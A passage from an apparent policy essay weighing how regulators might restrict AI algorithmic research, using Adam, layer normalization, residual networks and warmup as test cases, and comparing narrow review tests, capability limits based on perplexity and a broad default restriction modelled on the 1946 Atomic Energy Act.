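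AI agents make this harder, since they can try changes to a training method without a person choosing each one. The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 of them could repeat all the experiments in the AdamW paper in about 46 minutes and those in the RMSNorm paper in about six hours. Small models use chips less efficiently, so the real times would be longer, but an agent could still test many ideas in a month.

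Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were not obviously capable enough for this difficulty to matter much. A year later, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, although they were less sure how much this would speed up AI development. An auditor inside a company could read the records of what its agents had tried, but would then have to pick out a technique as important as Adam from thousands of small changes.

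Regulators could instead limit what the finished model can do. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki for common limits based partly on perplexity. An improvement in perplexity would count towards such a limit whether it came from more chips, a published optimizer or an agent's unpublished tweak, so nobody would have to classify Adam. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be.

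Even so, companies could keep collecting better methods while staying under the limit, so anyone who later broke it would need less compute. Something similar already happens when a company pauses only its largest run. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks but continued smaller-scale research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that this research would make up for some of the lost time.

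Fist and colleagues would set thresholds for automated AI research and, if companies crossed one, give them incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. This would be less demanding for a regulator than a ban, since a mistake would only shift some money and staff. Someone would still have to decide which research was riskiest, and few people in 2016 would have named layer normalization.

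### The case for a broad rule

Only a broad rule would have stopped these four techniques at publication. The narrower tests would have allowed them or, in the case of the whitelist, restricted only their use in large runs. Scher and colleagues argue that progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let the other keep improving. They also expect that large improvements have yet to be discovered, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

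Under a broad rule, nobody has to predict which paper will matter. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons unless a commission decided to release it. Applied to AI, the same default would have covered warmup even if nobody understood what it did. The courts have never settled whether this default is constitutional when private citizens produce the information. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped the case.

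The false alarms also look less serious from this point of view. If most of the 95 unnecessary refusals concerned optimizers no better than Adam, users of AI would have lost little. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Someone should be willing to refuse many harmless papers to stop one important one if they accept that estimate and think research restrictions would substantially reduce the danger, but not if they think the danger is remote or that other countries would make the same discoveries anyway.

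A broad rule could also slow progress even without catching every violation. Most researchers want legal, paid work, as Scher and colleagues point out, so many would change subjects if theirs could no longer be funded or published. The Adam paper had two authors, the layer normalization paper three and the original residual-network paper four. If a few such groups had switched to other topics in 2014, the techniques might have taken years longer to appear.

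Hidden computing power strengthens the argument. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. If published methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the remaining 1.5 per cent could do as much as about 40 per cent of all existing chips can do today. Legitimate developers would benefit from the same methods, but a hidden project may only need to reach a dangerous level of capability, not overtake everyone else.

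The most obvious drawback of a broad rule is that it would restrict a great deal of useful work. An exemption for medical applications doesn't solve this, because an optimizer that trains a better tumour detector may also train a better language model. The relevant research also extends beyond AI. AdaGrad came out of general work on optimization, so a strict reviewer might have had to read papers by mathematicians who had never trained a neural network. Scher and colleagues hope for negligible harm outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it.

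They also accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. Only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon will find this comparison persuasive.

How much useful work a broad rule would prevent depends on when it starts. In late 2014, it would have stopped progress in image recognition before residual networks, leaving people working on medical scans or self-driving cars with shallower, less accurate models. If the same rule started today, they would lose future improvements, including cheaper training and lower energy use, but they could still build specialized systems with Adam, normalization, residual connections, warmup and everything built on them since.
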